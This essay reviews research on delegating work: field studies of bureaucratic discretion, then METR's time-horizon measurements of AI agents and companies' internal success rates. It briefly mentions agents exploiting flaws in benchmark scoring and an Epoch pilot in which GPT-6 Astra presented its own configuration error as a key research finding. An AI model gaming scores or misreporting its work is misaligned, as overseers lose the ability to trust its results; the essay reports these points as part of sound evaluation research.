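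Rasul and Rogger found that project completion rates were 18% higher when officials' autonomy was one standard deviation higher. In the published version, incentive and monitoring practices were associated with lower completion rates. Aghion and Tirole's model would predict this pattern if monitoring discouraged initiative. The same pattern would appear if governments monitored failing organisations more closely, or gave more autonomy to those that already completed their projects.

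The researchers measured management practices for each organisation, not for each of the 4,700 projects, so the comparison rests on 63 organisations. This makes it harder to separate the effect of autonomy from other differences between, say, a ministry of works and a ministry of health. The study is still useful because outside engineers judged the results, so employees weren't rating both their own freedom and their own work. Rasul and Rogger recorded each project's complexity, but this can't stand in for its length. Complexity probably rises with length, yet a long road over flat ground may be simpler to build than a small hospital.

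### Aid projects in unpredictable places

Foreign aid shows how discretion might matter more when plans go out of date. Headquarters may be thousands of miles from the project, and field staff often know things they can't easily prove, such as which local official keeps promises. In *When Reporting Undermines Performance*, Honig examines how political pressure on an aid agency affects such projects by limiting the agency's freedom to act. An agency that must constantly justify itself to its funders may steer staff towards whatever is easy to report.

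The study covers evaluations of more than 14,000 projects by nine organisations, according to the Center for Global Development, a think tank. Honig measured autonomy partly through surveys of experts and partly through the organisations' answers to monitoring surveys about aid practices. He measured how unpredictable each setting was with an index of state fragility, and each project's success with its overall rating.

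Performance fell less in difficult settings at aid agencies with more autonomy. According to an Oxfam blog post on an early version of Honig's research, projects run by USAID, then the main American aid agency, scored about 20% worse in fragile countries than in simpler environments. Honig estimated that the gap would have been only about 2% if USAID had had as much autonomy as DFID, Britain's aid department at the time.

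The 2% is a statistical model's prediction, because USAID never had that much autonomy. The comparison covers only nine organisations, so part of the difference could come from something else that distinguishes the more autonomous ones, such as better staff in fragile countries. Agencies may well grade their own projects generously, but if an agency does this for all its projects, its scores rise in stable and fragile countries alike and the gap between them stays roughly the same.

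Holmström's model gives a reason to expect Honig's result. In an unpredictable country, headquarters can rule out fewer actions in advance, so field staff's knowledge is worth more. Honig tested unpredictability, which is related to project length but distinct from it. A two-year project in a stable country may go almost entirely to plan, while a six-month project in a civil war needs a new plan every few weeks. A principal who set discretion by length alone would give more to the stable project.

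### Should inspectors choose whom to inspect?

In *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018) tested how often to check and who should choose what to check, whereas the procurement experiment tested whether someone should approve a decision in advance. The researchers worked with an environmental regulator in India that inspects industrial plants for pollution. For one group of plants, they doubled the rate of inspections and required the regulator to assign the extra visits at random, which removed its discretion over where those visits went.

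The plants that received twice as many inspections complied only slightly more. Duflo and colleagues suggest that the extra inspections were badly targeted. When the regulator chose which plants to inspect, it concentrated on those it expected to be dirty. Duflo and colleagues estimate that half of all plants received fewer than one inspection a year, while those the regulator expected to be dirtiest might receive ten.

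They then used the experimental results in a model of how the regulator and the plants behave. In their simulations, an inspection the regulator chose reduced pollution three times as much as a random one. The experiment measured the weak effect of random visits directly, but the threefold difference also depends on the model being right.

Duflo and colleagues found that the regulator knew little about how much individual plants polluted, and that better monitoring would reduce emissions. Its staff still had an advantage because they could choose which plants to inspect better than a random draw would. Even poor local knowledge can therefore be useful to a principal who can check only some of the work, as long as it helps to find where problems are most likely.

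Of the five studies, this one comes closest to testing the review interval, because the researchers deliberately changed how often checks took place. But running a factory has no completion date, so the study can't show how often to check a task of a given length. It does show that doubling the number of checks can achieve little if nobody directs them to where the problems are.

### When local judgement makes things worse

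Hiring managers seem well placed to use local knowledge because they meet the applicants, know the workplace and may notice qualities that a test misses. In *Discretion in Hiring*, Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015) studied what happened when companies introduced a job test but let managers overrule its recommendations.

*Discretion in Hiring* covers 131 locations of 15 firms that employed low-skilled service workers. The firms introduced a hiring test at different times in different places, so the researchers could compare locations that had it with locations that didn't yet. The paper reports that testing increased the time new workers stayed in the job by about 15%. Among managers who faced similar applicants, those who more often overruled the test hired workers who left sooner.

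If managers had made exceptions only when they knew something useful that the test missed, more exceptions should have led to better hires. Hoffman and colleagues conclude that managers often overruled the test because they were biased or mistaken. After checking hourly output at some of the firms, they thought it unlikely that managers were accepting shorter stays in return for better workers.

The result is consistent with Holmström's model. A good test helps the firm in the same way as the survey that narrowed the range of possible costs for the road repair. Once the firm has learned much of what the manager knows from the test, the manager's remaining knowledge may no longer make up for the manager's bias, even though the same discretion could have been worthwhile before. The basic model leaves out mistakes, since Holmström's delegate always knows the right answer. A manager who is confidently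 wrong about applicants can do harm even while wanting what the firm wants.

The finding is consistent with allowing some exceptions. Managers who make many exceptions may be overruling the test in doubtful cases, while those who make few may save them for applicants they have strong evidence about. A firm could limit how many exceptions each manager makes and ask for a written reason each time. This would let managers act on unusual knowledge but discourage them from overruling the test on a hunch.

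Task length was not part of this study either, but feedback took unusually long for such a small task. A manager can overrule a test score in a minute but may not find out for months whether the new worker stays. By then, a manager who hires every week will have made many more decisions based on the same mistaken judgement.

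## How long a task can AI agents complete reliably?

Researchers have directly measured how AI agents' success changes with the length of a task, which the field studies of officials, inspectors and hiring managers did not test. The best-known figures come from METR, a research non-profit that estimates time horizons for leading models. An agent with a 50% time horizon of two hours should fail about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours, and few principals would call that reliable.

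### How METR measures a time horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, introduced the method. It has five steps:

1. METR assembles tasks that a computer can score. The first suite had 170, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and they ranged from a second to about 30 hours of human work.
2. Skilled people attempt the tasks against the clock. METR uses the geometric mean of the successful times as the task's working time. The geometric mean of one hour and four hours, for example, is two hours.
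3. The agent attempts each task six times, starting afresh each time. METR looks for runs in which the agent exploited a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task.
4. METR fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the logarithm of the working time.
5. The 50% horizon is the working time at which the curve passes 50%, and the 80% horizon is the working time at which it passes 80%.

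One of the shortest tasks, picking out which of four files is a shell script, takes a person three seconds. Fixing a bug in the input files for a molecular simulation takes nine minutes. Writing a script that converts data from one format to another, with only example files to show the rules, takes 56 minutes. One eight-hour task is to get a 30-fold speedup from a program that tests trading strategies.

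The people METR hires have about five years of relevant experience on average. According to *Review measuring AI ability to complete long software tasks*, METR paid them extra for speed or success, and counted an attempt as a failure if they gave up, submitted a wrong answer or ran out of time after eight hours. In the original data, 286 of their 558 attempts (51%) at tasks of a minute or more succeeded. An agent that succeeds half the time therefore compares more favourably with these contractors than it would with engineers who already know the code.

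Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, write METR's curve as

ln(p ÷ (1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t

where *p* is the chance of success and *t* is the working time. The fraction *p* ÷ (1 − *p*) is the odds of success, which are 1 at a 50% chance and 4 at an 80% chance. A more capable agent has a higher α. The slope β determines how fast the odds fall as tasks get longer. At the 50% horizon the left side is zero, so the horizon is 2^(α/β).

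GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, makes a good historical example. METR put its 50% horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes and its 80% horizon at 25 minutes, as tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, noted at the time. Those two points are enough to recover the slope:

β = ln 4 ÷ log₂(137 ÷ 25) ≈ 0.56

Each doubling of the working time therefore cuts the odds of success by about 43%. On this curve, GPT-5 had about a 66% chance of completing a one-hour task and a 26% chance of completing an eight-hour one.

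Many principals need a success rate far above 80%. The same curve implies that GPT-5 would succeed 99% of the time on tasks about 29 seconds long, which is 281 times shorter than its 50% horizon.

METR declines to publish 99% horizons. Measuring them would take many more tasks, and these would have to be so short that designing them and timing people on them would be hard. A few faulty tasks could also ruin the result, since even a perfect agent can't score above 99% if the scoring is broken on one task in a hundred. METR's half-minute tasks are also single steps that need no tools, like picking the shell script, so a horizon of 29 seconds would be very weak evidence of how well an agent works on a real project.

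### Does an agent have a half-life?

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simpler curve. Ord, a researcher at Oxford, supposed that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of working time, however far it has already got. If *T* is the agent's 50% horizon, its chance of completing a task of length *t* is

p = 2^(−t/T)

This is the formula for radioactive decay, and *T* is the agent's half-life. The model is consistent with long tasks being chains of steps in which failing any step means failing the task, because the agent doesn't recover from its mistakes. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent that completes 90% of one-hour tasks should complete 81% of two-hour tasks.

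In Ord's model, an agent that can do a day's work can't necessarily do two days' work, because it has to succeed on both days. If it has a 50% chance of succeeding each day, it has only a 25% chance of completing both.

Under the model, the horizon at any success rate *q* is the half-life times ln *q* ÷ ln 0.5. So the 80% horizon should be 0.32 times the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon should be 1/69 of it.

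Ord compared his curve with METR's for six agents and judged that his fitted about as well overall, with one adjustable number per agent instead of two. He did not test this formally and said that someone should. The best model then available, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had an 80% horizon a quarter as long as its 50% horizon. Ord's curve predicts a ratio of 0.32, which he thought was close enough given the noise in the data.

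GPT-5 came out three months after Ord's essay, so it is a fair test of his idea. Under that idea, its 80% horizon should have been 44 minutes, but METR's figure was 25 minutes. The table compares Ord's curve with METR's at other success rates.

| Required success rate | Longest task for GPT-5 on METR's curve | Longest task on the half-life model |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 29 seconds | 2 minutes |
| 90% | 9 minutes | 21 minutes |
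| 80% | 25 minutes | 44 minutes |
| 50% | 2.3 hours | 2.3 hours |
| 25% | 8.8 hours | 4.6 hours |
| 10% | 34 hours | 7.6 hours |

The half-life also predicts longer 80% horizons than other models achieve. Based on their 50% horizons, it predicts about 30 minutes for o3 and 28 minutes for Claude Opus 4, but tdo lists both at 20 minutes. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were generally about a fifth as long as 50% horizons, rather than the third a half-life predicts. Agents fail more often on short tasks and succeed more often on long ones than a half-life predicts.

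Ord's possible explanation is that tasks of the same length can differ in difficulty. Suppose GPT-5 had a half-life of 37 minutes on half of the tasks and 20 hours on the other half. Its average success rate would then fall to 80% at 26 minutes and to 50% at 137 minutes, almost exactly as METR found. GPT-5's results are therefore evidence against a single failure rate for all tasks, but they are consistent with a constant rate within each task. They don't prove that the rate is constant, because other mixtures would fit too. A principal who timed checks by one average rate would check hard tasks too rarely and easy ones too often.

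People's success rate also fell more slowly with task length than a constant failure rate predicts. In Kwa and colleagues' data, people succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half. At a constant failure rate, they would have succeeded on about 0.4% of 12-hour tasks, but they succeeded on more than 20%. Ord suggested that this might be because people are better than agents at correcting earlier mistakes. He also pointed out that the data combine people of different ability, which would produce the same pattern even if nobody corrected any mistakes.

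### Two common misreadings

An agent may succeed consistently on some tasks at its 50% horizon and fail consistently on others. METR found that on tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, which are close to GPT-5's horizon, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

This greatly affects the value of trying again. Suppose the agent succeeds half the time on the tasks with mixed results. If it fails a task once, there is a two-thirds chance that it always fails that task, so a second attempt has only about a one in six chance of success. If the agent had an even chance on every task, the second attempt would succeed half the time. Similarly, an agent that has succeeded once has about a five in six chance of succeeding again at the same task. A principal who hands over the same job every month can therefore learn a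 lot from a single trial.

The thirds are approximate, partly because six runs are too few to distinguish certain success from very likely success. An agent with a 90% chance of completing a task would still succeed in all six runs about half the time.

The other misreading is to treat the horizon, which is measured in human working time, as the agent's run time. METR says that agents finish faster than people largely because they take fewer actions. They often write a program in one go, where a person would build it in stages, and they need to look up less. A long run doesn't establish a long horizon either. Nijkamp and colleagues' agent ran for ten days, but measuring a horizon for that kind of work would require timing people doing it and counting how often agents succeed.

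### From two seconds to a working week

Kwa and colleagues found that the 50% time horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, from two seconds for GPT-2 to about 50 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In January 2026, METR enlarged its suite to 228 tasks and re-estimated the time horizons of 14 models. The table gives some of the revised figures, followed by a figure for Claude Opus 4.6 from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* by Cotra (2026), who works at METR.

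| Model | Released | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 0.5 to 1.8 hours |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

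METR's second estimate of GPT-5's horizon was 55% higher than its first, although the model was the same. METR attributes such changes mainly to the new mix of tasks and to random variation between runs. Its estimates for o3 also varied. The first was 92 minutes and the January figure was 121. The revised version of the original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), put it at about 110 minutes.

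METR calculates the confidence intervals by repeatedly redrawing tasks and runs at random from its data and refitting the curve, so the intervals mostly reflect how much the answer might change with a different set of tasks. *You're gonna need a bigger boat benchmark METR*, a critique posted on the forum LessWrong, objects that they are too wide to tell apart models whose abilities obviously differ. This is a fair objection to the estimates of each model's horizon, but it is weaker for ranking two models, because both attempt the same tasks and an unusually easy set would raise both scores.

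The intervals widened as agents began to succeed at nearly everything in the suite. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already described the enlarged suite as nearly saturated. The suite had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but METR had timed people on only five of them, and the working times for the other 26 were estimates. Cotra counts 19 software engineering tasks longer than eight hours, of which Opus 4.6 solved 14 at least once and four reliably.

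On 8 May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Suppose an agent's measured success rate at 16 hours is 50%, and its success falls with task length as steeply as GPT-5's. If the true rate at 16 hours is 60%, the agent's 50% horizon is about 26 hours, and if the true rate is 40%, the horizon is about 10 hours. An error of ten percentage points is about two tasks out of 19. METR had so few tasks longer than 16 hours that it had little evidence of the task length at which the agent's success rate would drop.

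METR's update of 20 November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), uses a new suite of tasks. According to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), the suite adds tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than the original ones, and more open-ended tasks, some of which require judgement and were harder for the models. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report by The Information that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks of about a working week, and that the time horizon doubles about every 3.6 months.

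These two figures fit the earlier record well. At that rate, Opus 4.6's 12 hours in February would have grown to about 46 hours by September, when GPT-6 Astra was available. A doubling time of 3.6 months, or about 110 days, is within the confidence interval of METR's January estimate for models released since 2023, which was 131 days with an interval of 107 to 161. It is at the fast end of that interval, but doesn't by itself show that progress has sped up since January.

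A doubling time of 3.6 months is still much faster than most forecasts based on the seven-month trend. In their simplest extrapolation, Kwa and colleagues predicted that agents would reach a horizon of one working month (167 hours) between late 2028 and early 2031. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, agents with a 40-hour horizon would reach 167 hours in about seven months. In January 2026, Cotra's median forecast for the end of the year was 24 hours, and she gave only a one in five chance of more than about 40. By March she expected more than 100 hours.

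### What current agents can do at higher success rates

The 40-hour database migration is about as long as the current horizon of one working week. If that figure is a 50% horizon, like METR's earlier headline figures, the manager should expect an agent such as GPT-6 Astra to fail at jobs of this length about half the time.

The two curves give a rough range for the length of task such an agent could complete 80% or 99% of the time, though no simple rule gives that length. If its success rate falls with task length as GPT-5's did, its 80% horizon is about seven hours and its 99% horizon is under nine minutes. On Ord's model, the 80% horizon is 13 hours and the 99% horizon is 35 minutes. Nguyen and Fithian offer some support for using another model's slope. When they gave every model the same slope, the curve predicted held-out results better than METR's separate slopes did on 11 of 12 measures.

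METR expects horizons at higher success rates to grow at a similar pace, because its 50% and 80% horizons have. If the pace stays at 3.6 months per doubling, the 80% horizon would reach a working week about nine months after the 50% horizon does on GPT-5's curve, or six months after on Ord's. The 99% horizon would reach it between 22 and 29 months after the 50% horizon. These delays are estimates for the kind of task METR tests, and the 99% estimate extends both curves far beyond the success rates METR has measured.

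The manager could instead split the migration into parts of about seven hours, each with roughly an 80% chance of success. That would help only if someone found and fixed each failure before the next part built on it.

### Are the statistics sound?

METR's formula assumes that each doubling of the working time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian tested this assumption on METR's data for 228 tasks and 26 models. They replaced this straight-line relationship with a flexible curve shared by all the models, and checked how well it predicted results they had left out of the fit. Difficulty rose roughly as METR assumed over most of the range, but hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes. Moving from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

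The horizon doubled about 6.5 times between GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5, but almost half of those doublings took place below 30 minutes, where they meant little. Growth in that range can't account for the recent pace, because the horizon grew from one hour to about 12 between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.6, doubling every three to four months. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential growth.

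The flat stretch also makes some 80% horizons sensitive to measurement error. Where success barely changes with task length, a small error in the measured success rate can move the horizon by many minutes. GPT-5's 80% horizon, 25 minutes, was within the flat stretch. Ord's model doesn't predict such a stretch. With a half-life of 137 minutes, it predicts that GPT-5's success rate would fall steadily from 99% on two-minute tasks to 86% on 30-minute tasks.

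Another weakness is that METR's calculation treats every working time as exact, although the times are uncertain. Nguyen and Fithian report that people typically made about four attempts at each task, and that for 29% of tasks METR used an expert's estimate because it had no valid timings.

ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, carried this uncertainty through to the results, which widened the confidence intervals for the horizons by 14%. Accounting for people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47%. A task that half the people fail is probably longer than the successful times alone suggest. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a horizon of 40 hours could be anything from 17 to 92 hours.

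The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of ErnestScribbler's analysis. If every recorded working time were half what it should be, every horizon would be too, but the ratio between an old model's horizon and a new one's would stay the same. The doubling time would be wrong only if the error varied with the length of the task. That could happen if METR gave the hardest tasks to its strongest people, whose speed would make long tasks look shorter than they are for a typical professional. Agents would then be improving faster than METR estimates. ErnestScribbler could not test this and has asked METR for the data.

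For someone deciding what to delegate today, the current length of METR's time horizon matters more than its trend, and that length depends heavily on whose time METR measures. Kwa and colleagues found that, on a small set of METR's own code changes, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained the code. A job that takes a contractor 40 hours might therefore take a maintainer between two and eight. A manager who asks the firm's own engineers how long a job would take, and compares their answer directly with METR's horizon, would greatly overestimate the agent's chances of completing it.

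### Tasks longer than a few weeks

Cotra doubts that the time horizon will stay meaningful as it grows to weeks and months. A one-hour debugging job is almost impossible to split between people, because each step depends on what the last one showed. A day's work, such as writing a simple browser game, can be divided, but the parts affect one another. A month's work can be divided quite well, and people nearly always break up work that would take one person several years.

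If most long projects are collections of shorter tasks, agents that could consistently do 80-hour tasks might be able to contribute to a project of any size. Some agents would divide up the work and keep the records, and others would carry out the parts. Cotra thinks this arrangement probably won't work completely. People on a large project benefit from an understanding of the whole that written tickets can't fully convey, and it might take two months to divide a six-month project into parts that can be done without that understanding. But she expects the arrangement to work for a surprisingly large share of software projects, because agents can write and read far more documentation than people have patience for.

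One of her colleagues at METR has suggested measuring a task's difficulty by how long it would take a large team rather than one person. By that measure, the Bun translation would be much shorter than three engineer-years, because a large enough team could translate all the files at the same time.

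## Do the measured horizons hold in real work?

METR's time horizons come from tasks that METR selected, set up and mostly scored by computer. Employers' tasks are seldom set up so neatly or scored so easily. In 2026 OpenAI and Google published figures on the work their staff give to AI agents, and the agents' success rates dropped at much shorter task lengths than METR's horizons would suggest.

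### What OpenAI's researchers delegate

OpenAI has reported twice on how its researchers use coding agents. The first report, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), came out on 6 September and describes the method:

1. OpenAI looked at the sessions in which members of its research organisation gave work to coding agents. This group includes people who build infrastructure or manage projects, and the records cover most of their use but not all of it.
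2. An AI classifier looked for evidence of how each task turned out and judged whether the agent had succeeded.
3. OpenAI grouped the tasks by the estimated time a person would need.
4. It left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain, and noted whether a person had intervened along the way.

The sample contains only tasks that staff chose to delegate, and the task lengths are estimates, whereas METR times people on many of its tasks. Leaving out tasks with uncertain outcomes also biases the sample towards work whose result is easy to recognise.

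OpenAI updated the method for its second *Research acceleration* report, published on 18 November 2026. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the main results.

| Tasks | Period | Completed without human intervention |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours of human effort | March | 23% |
| 2 to 4 hours of human effort | October | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours of human effort | March | 13% |
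| 4 to 8 hours of human effort | October | 35% |
| Monitoring training runs for problems | 1 August to 18 October | 79% |
| Writing inference and serving code | 1 August to 18 October | 25% |

A training run is the long computation that produces a model. Inference and serving code runs the finished model for users.

In this table, a task doesn't count as a success if a researcher corrected the agent before it finished. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that agents "fail 75%" of inference coding tasks, but some of those tasks may have succeeded after an intervention. In the September data, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had involved at least one intervention. If that was still true in October, the 35% that agents completed alone would be less than half of all successes, so more than 70% of the tasks would have succeeded in the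 end. This is a rough guess because the method changed.

It would help explain why OpenAI's researchers value agents that usually need help with half a day's work. In a hypothetical survey, the median researcher would give up 30% of their team's computing power or 40% of its staff to keep the agents.

Success fell with task length about as steeply as it does on METR's tasks. In the October figures, the odds of success were 37% lower in the longer band, where tasks are twice as long, than in the shorter one. GPT-5's odds on METR's suite fall by 43% with each doubling. The kind of work made a much bigger difference. The odds of success were 11 times higher for monitoring training runs than for writing inference code, and at the October rate a task would have to become about 39 times longer for the odds to fall that much. Some of this difference may be due to length, because the rate for each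 kind of work combines tasks of different lengths and monitoring tasks may be shorter.

OpenAI also said in September that fewer people were coming to several teams' office hours for help with experiments, and that one team had stopped holding them. Staff said agents were very good at troubleshooting research infrastructure. But high-level planning made up a tiny share of what agents wrote, so the success rates are very weak evidence of how well an agent would plan a research project.

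### The tasks change as the agents improve

OpenAI cautioned that researchers may have changed what they assign to agents. The rise since March could therefore overstate or understate any improvement in the agents.

If staff delegate harder tasks over time, the average success rate understates how much agents have improved. Suppose that in March, 80% of the three-hour tasks staff delegate are easy, and agents complete 50% of the easy tasks and 10% of the hard ones. The overall success rate is 42%. By October, agents complete 75% of the easy tasks and 30% of the hard ones, but only 40% of the delegated tasks are easy, so the overall rate is 48%. It has risen by only six percentage points, although agents have improved by at least 20 points on both kinds of task.

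If staff instead learn which tasks agents do badly and stop delegating them, the average rises even when the agents stay the same. This is harder to spot because tasks that nobody delegated leave no record.

Some evidence suggests that people are getting more ambitious. In *The Shift to Agentic AI*, Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026) studied the use of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. In the first half of 2026, the share of individual users who submitted at least one request estimated at more than eight hours of human work rose nearly tenfold. This makes a fixed mix of tasks unlikely, but it doesn't show that OpenAI's researchers were choosing harder tasks within each band, because it concerns users outside OpenAI and the total length of requests.

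### Are the benchmark horizons tens of times too long?

Google has also published internal figures, in the model card for Gemini 4 Argon. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares Google's and OpenAI's figures with horizons based on benchmarks. The comparison uses an 80% success rate, and Naam derives the benchmark horizons by converting scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, into METR-style horizons.

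For the same models, the converted horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. The best model available on 1 September has a converted horizon of 26.7 hours. That is 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's, which implies internal 80% horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

Those are startlingly short for companies whose agents do so much of their work. But Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) also concludes that AI isn't significantly accelerating its AI research from end to end, although some components are becoming automated with people still involved. (That conclusion comes from a risk assessment, where little acceleration also means little risk, so Google has some interest in reaching it.)

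OpenAI's October success rates can be used to check Naam's figure of 12 minutes. If the two bands are treated as tasks of 2.8 and 5.7 hours, their geometric midpoints, a curve of METR's type fitted through the two points gives a 50% horizon of 2.2 hours and an 80% horizon of about 16 minutes, close to Naam's figure. Both 80% figures are extrapolations, because agents succeeded less than half the time even in the two-to-four-hour band, and the curve has to be extended to much shorter tasks to reach 80%. Ord's half-life model, fitted to that band alone, would put the 80% horizon at 49 minutes.

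The 26.7-hour figure is less secure. METR's 80% horizons are usually about a fifth of its 50% horizons, so an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours implies a 50% horizon of more than 130 hours, or over three working weeks. If the reported horizon of one working week is the 50% horizon, the 80% horizon is only 7.3 hours, assuming GPT-5's slope.

| Benchmark 80% horizon | Company 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
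| 26.7 hours (Naam, best model) | 9 minutes (Google) | 177 |
| 26.7 hours (Naam, best model) | 12 minutes (OpenAI, from Naam) | 133 |
| 26.7 hours (Naam, best model) | 16 minutes (OpenAI, two-band curve) | 98 |
| 7.3 hours (from a one-week 50% horizon) | 16 minutes (OpenAI, two-band curve) | 27 |

The triple-digit ratios depend on an extrapolated benchmark value that is probably too high, but Naam's figure of 33 for matched models holds up fairly well. At 50% success, where the company side needs little extrapolation, the two horizons are 40 hours and 2.2 hours, which still differ by a factor of 18.

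Naam also argues that OpenAI's internal horizon has been growing much more slowly than the benchmarks predict. Whether OpenAI's figures support this depends heavily on how the curves are fitted. With a separate curve for each month, the 80% horizon grew only from 13 to 16 minutes between March and October, which supports the claim, but the 50% horizon grew from 51 minutes to 2.2 hours, doubling every five months. If the curves for both months have the same slope, an assumption that Nguyen and Fithian found predicted METR's data better, horizons at every success rate doubled about every three and a half months, as fast as the pace reported for METR's own tasks. OpenAI's figures are therefore poor evidence that horizons at work are growing slowly, though they are good evidence that those horizons are short.

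### Where the difference could come from

METR and OpenAI may be basing task lengths on different people's working times. METR uses the time a skilled newcomer needs. If OpenAI's estimates reflect a researcher who already knows the project, they would be much shorter for the same task. Kwa and colleagues found a 5-to-18-fold difference between contractors and METR's own staff. At that ratio, a three-hour task at OpenAI could be a 15-to-54-hour task on METR's scale, and the 18-fold difference between the METR and OpenAI figures at 50% success would shrink to somewhere between no difference and about fourfold.

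This is probably the most important reply to Naam. But the shorter horizon is still the right one for a manager whose own staff estimate how long a job will take.

 

The tasks also differ. METR describes its tasks as much cleaner than most paid work, which tends to involve other people and results that no program can score. It found that agents did worse on its messier tasks. A METR task comes with everything the agent needs, whereas a researcher's request may depend on a conversation from last week or a preference that nobody wrote down. When the agent guesses wrong, the researcher steps in and the task no longer counts as an unaided success. Researchers also step in because they have changed their minds, so an intervention doesn't always mean that the agent failed.

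METR (2025) reports that AI agents' performance on real software tasks drops substantially when people judge their code as a whole instead of scoring it only with automated tests. The study used 18 issues from two large open-source code libraries, which the maintainers had resolved in 20 minutes to four hours. METR prepared a working environment for each issue so that the agents had a fair chance. It chose issues for which the person who wrote the original fix had also written tests, so that the same code could be scored both ways. Code can pass every test and still lack documentation, or handle a case that the tests don't cover in a way no maintainer would accept.

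Some real tasks are impossible. A researcher may ask an agent to find a bug that isn't there, or to speed up a program that is already about as fast as it can be. Naam lists impossible tasks among the objections to the argument, and they disproportionately affect results at high success rates. If a fifth of the tasks at every length were impossible, even a perfect agent would succeed on only 80% of them all. Counting only the possible tasks, OpenAI's October rates would be 57.5% and about 44%, and the 80% horizon would be 44 minutes instead of 16. The ratio of 27 in the table would fall to 10.

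The benchmarks have errors too, though most look too small to matter here. METR (2026) reported in March that its results were becoming more sensitive to choices of analysis as fewer tasks remained that agents couldn't do. Correcting one modelling mistake lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%, which is very small compared with a factor of 27. Converting an index score into a horizon adds another error, because a single score hides differences between subjects. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that the model scored 166 overall, 170 in mathematics and 164 in software engineering. Its overall score would therefore give too long a horizon for the software tasks that METR mostly uses.

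These explanations overlap, so their factors can't simply be multiplied, but together they could account for the whole difference. To test this, OpenAI could pay outside contractors to do a sample of the tasks its researchers delegated, time them, and have the same graders score the contractors' work and the agents'. Both sets of results would then be on the same scale.

### Epoch's attempt to hand over its own work

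Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI, has tested agents on tasks its staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research projects. The agents have to gather context and use tools, and Epoch judges the results by the standards it applies to employees. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that neither those two models nor the four others tested in the November round met those standards.

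In the October round, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, each meeting 65% of the items on which Epoch would judge an employee's work, according to *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026). A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could safely automate the task. At 65%, a manager would have rejected every piece of work or sent it back for revision.

A score of 65% on such a list is much further from success than it sounds. If an agent had an independent 65% chance of meeting each of ten items, it would meet all ten about 1% of the time. Even at 95% per item, it would meet them all only 60% of the time. Real items aren't independent, and the missed ones tend to be the hard ones. Hong and colleagues found that agents could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into experiments someone could run.

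In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the tested models' output limit too low, and 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models. A reader who saw only the write-up would have had little reason to doubt the finding, but a glance at the first few empty answers would have exposed the mistake early, when it was quick to correct.

Epoch's test is more realistic than METR's but harder to generalise from. It covers five categories of work at one small organisation, and the people whose jobs are in question set the standard. Epoch also removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. If Epoch keeps removing tasks that agents can do, agents will keep failing the rest however much they improve, so the list of removed tasks may become a better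 measure of progress than the score.

### Tasks without quick feedback

In one of the open-ended tasks in METR's November update, by Kinniment and colleagues, models designed new evaluations of AI systems for METR's researchers to score. METR's employees considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's summary of a report in *MIT Technology Review*. In another task, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

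The second result is easier to interpret because it includes a comparison with people. In the first, "useful" is a demanding test for a new evaluation, and we can't judge how badly the models did without knowing how many human proposals would have passed. Still, it is striking that the models produced no useful designs when the same generation of models can finish a week's work on tasks with a clear test of success.

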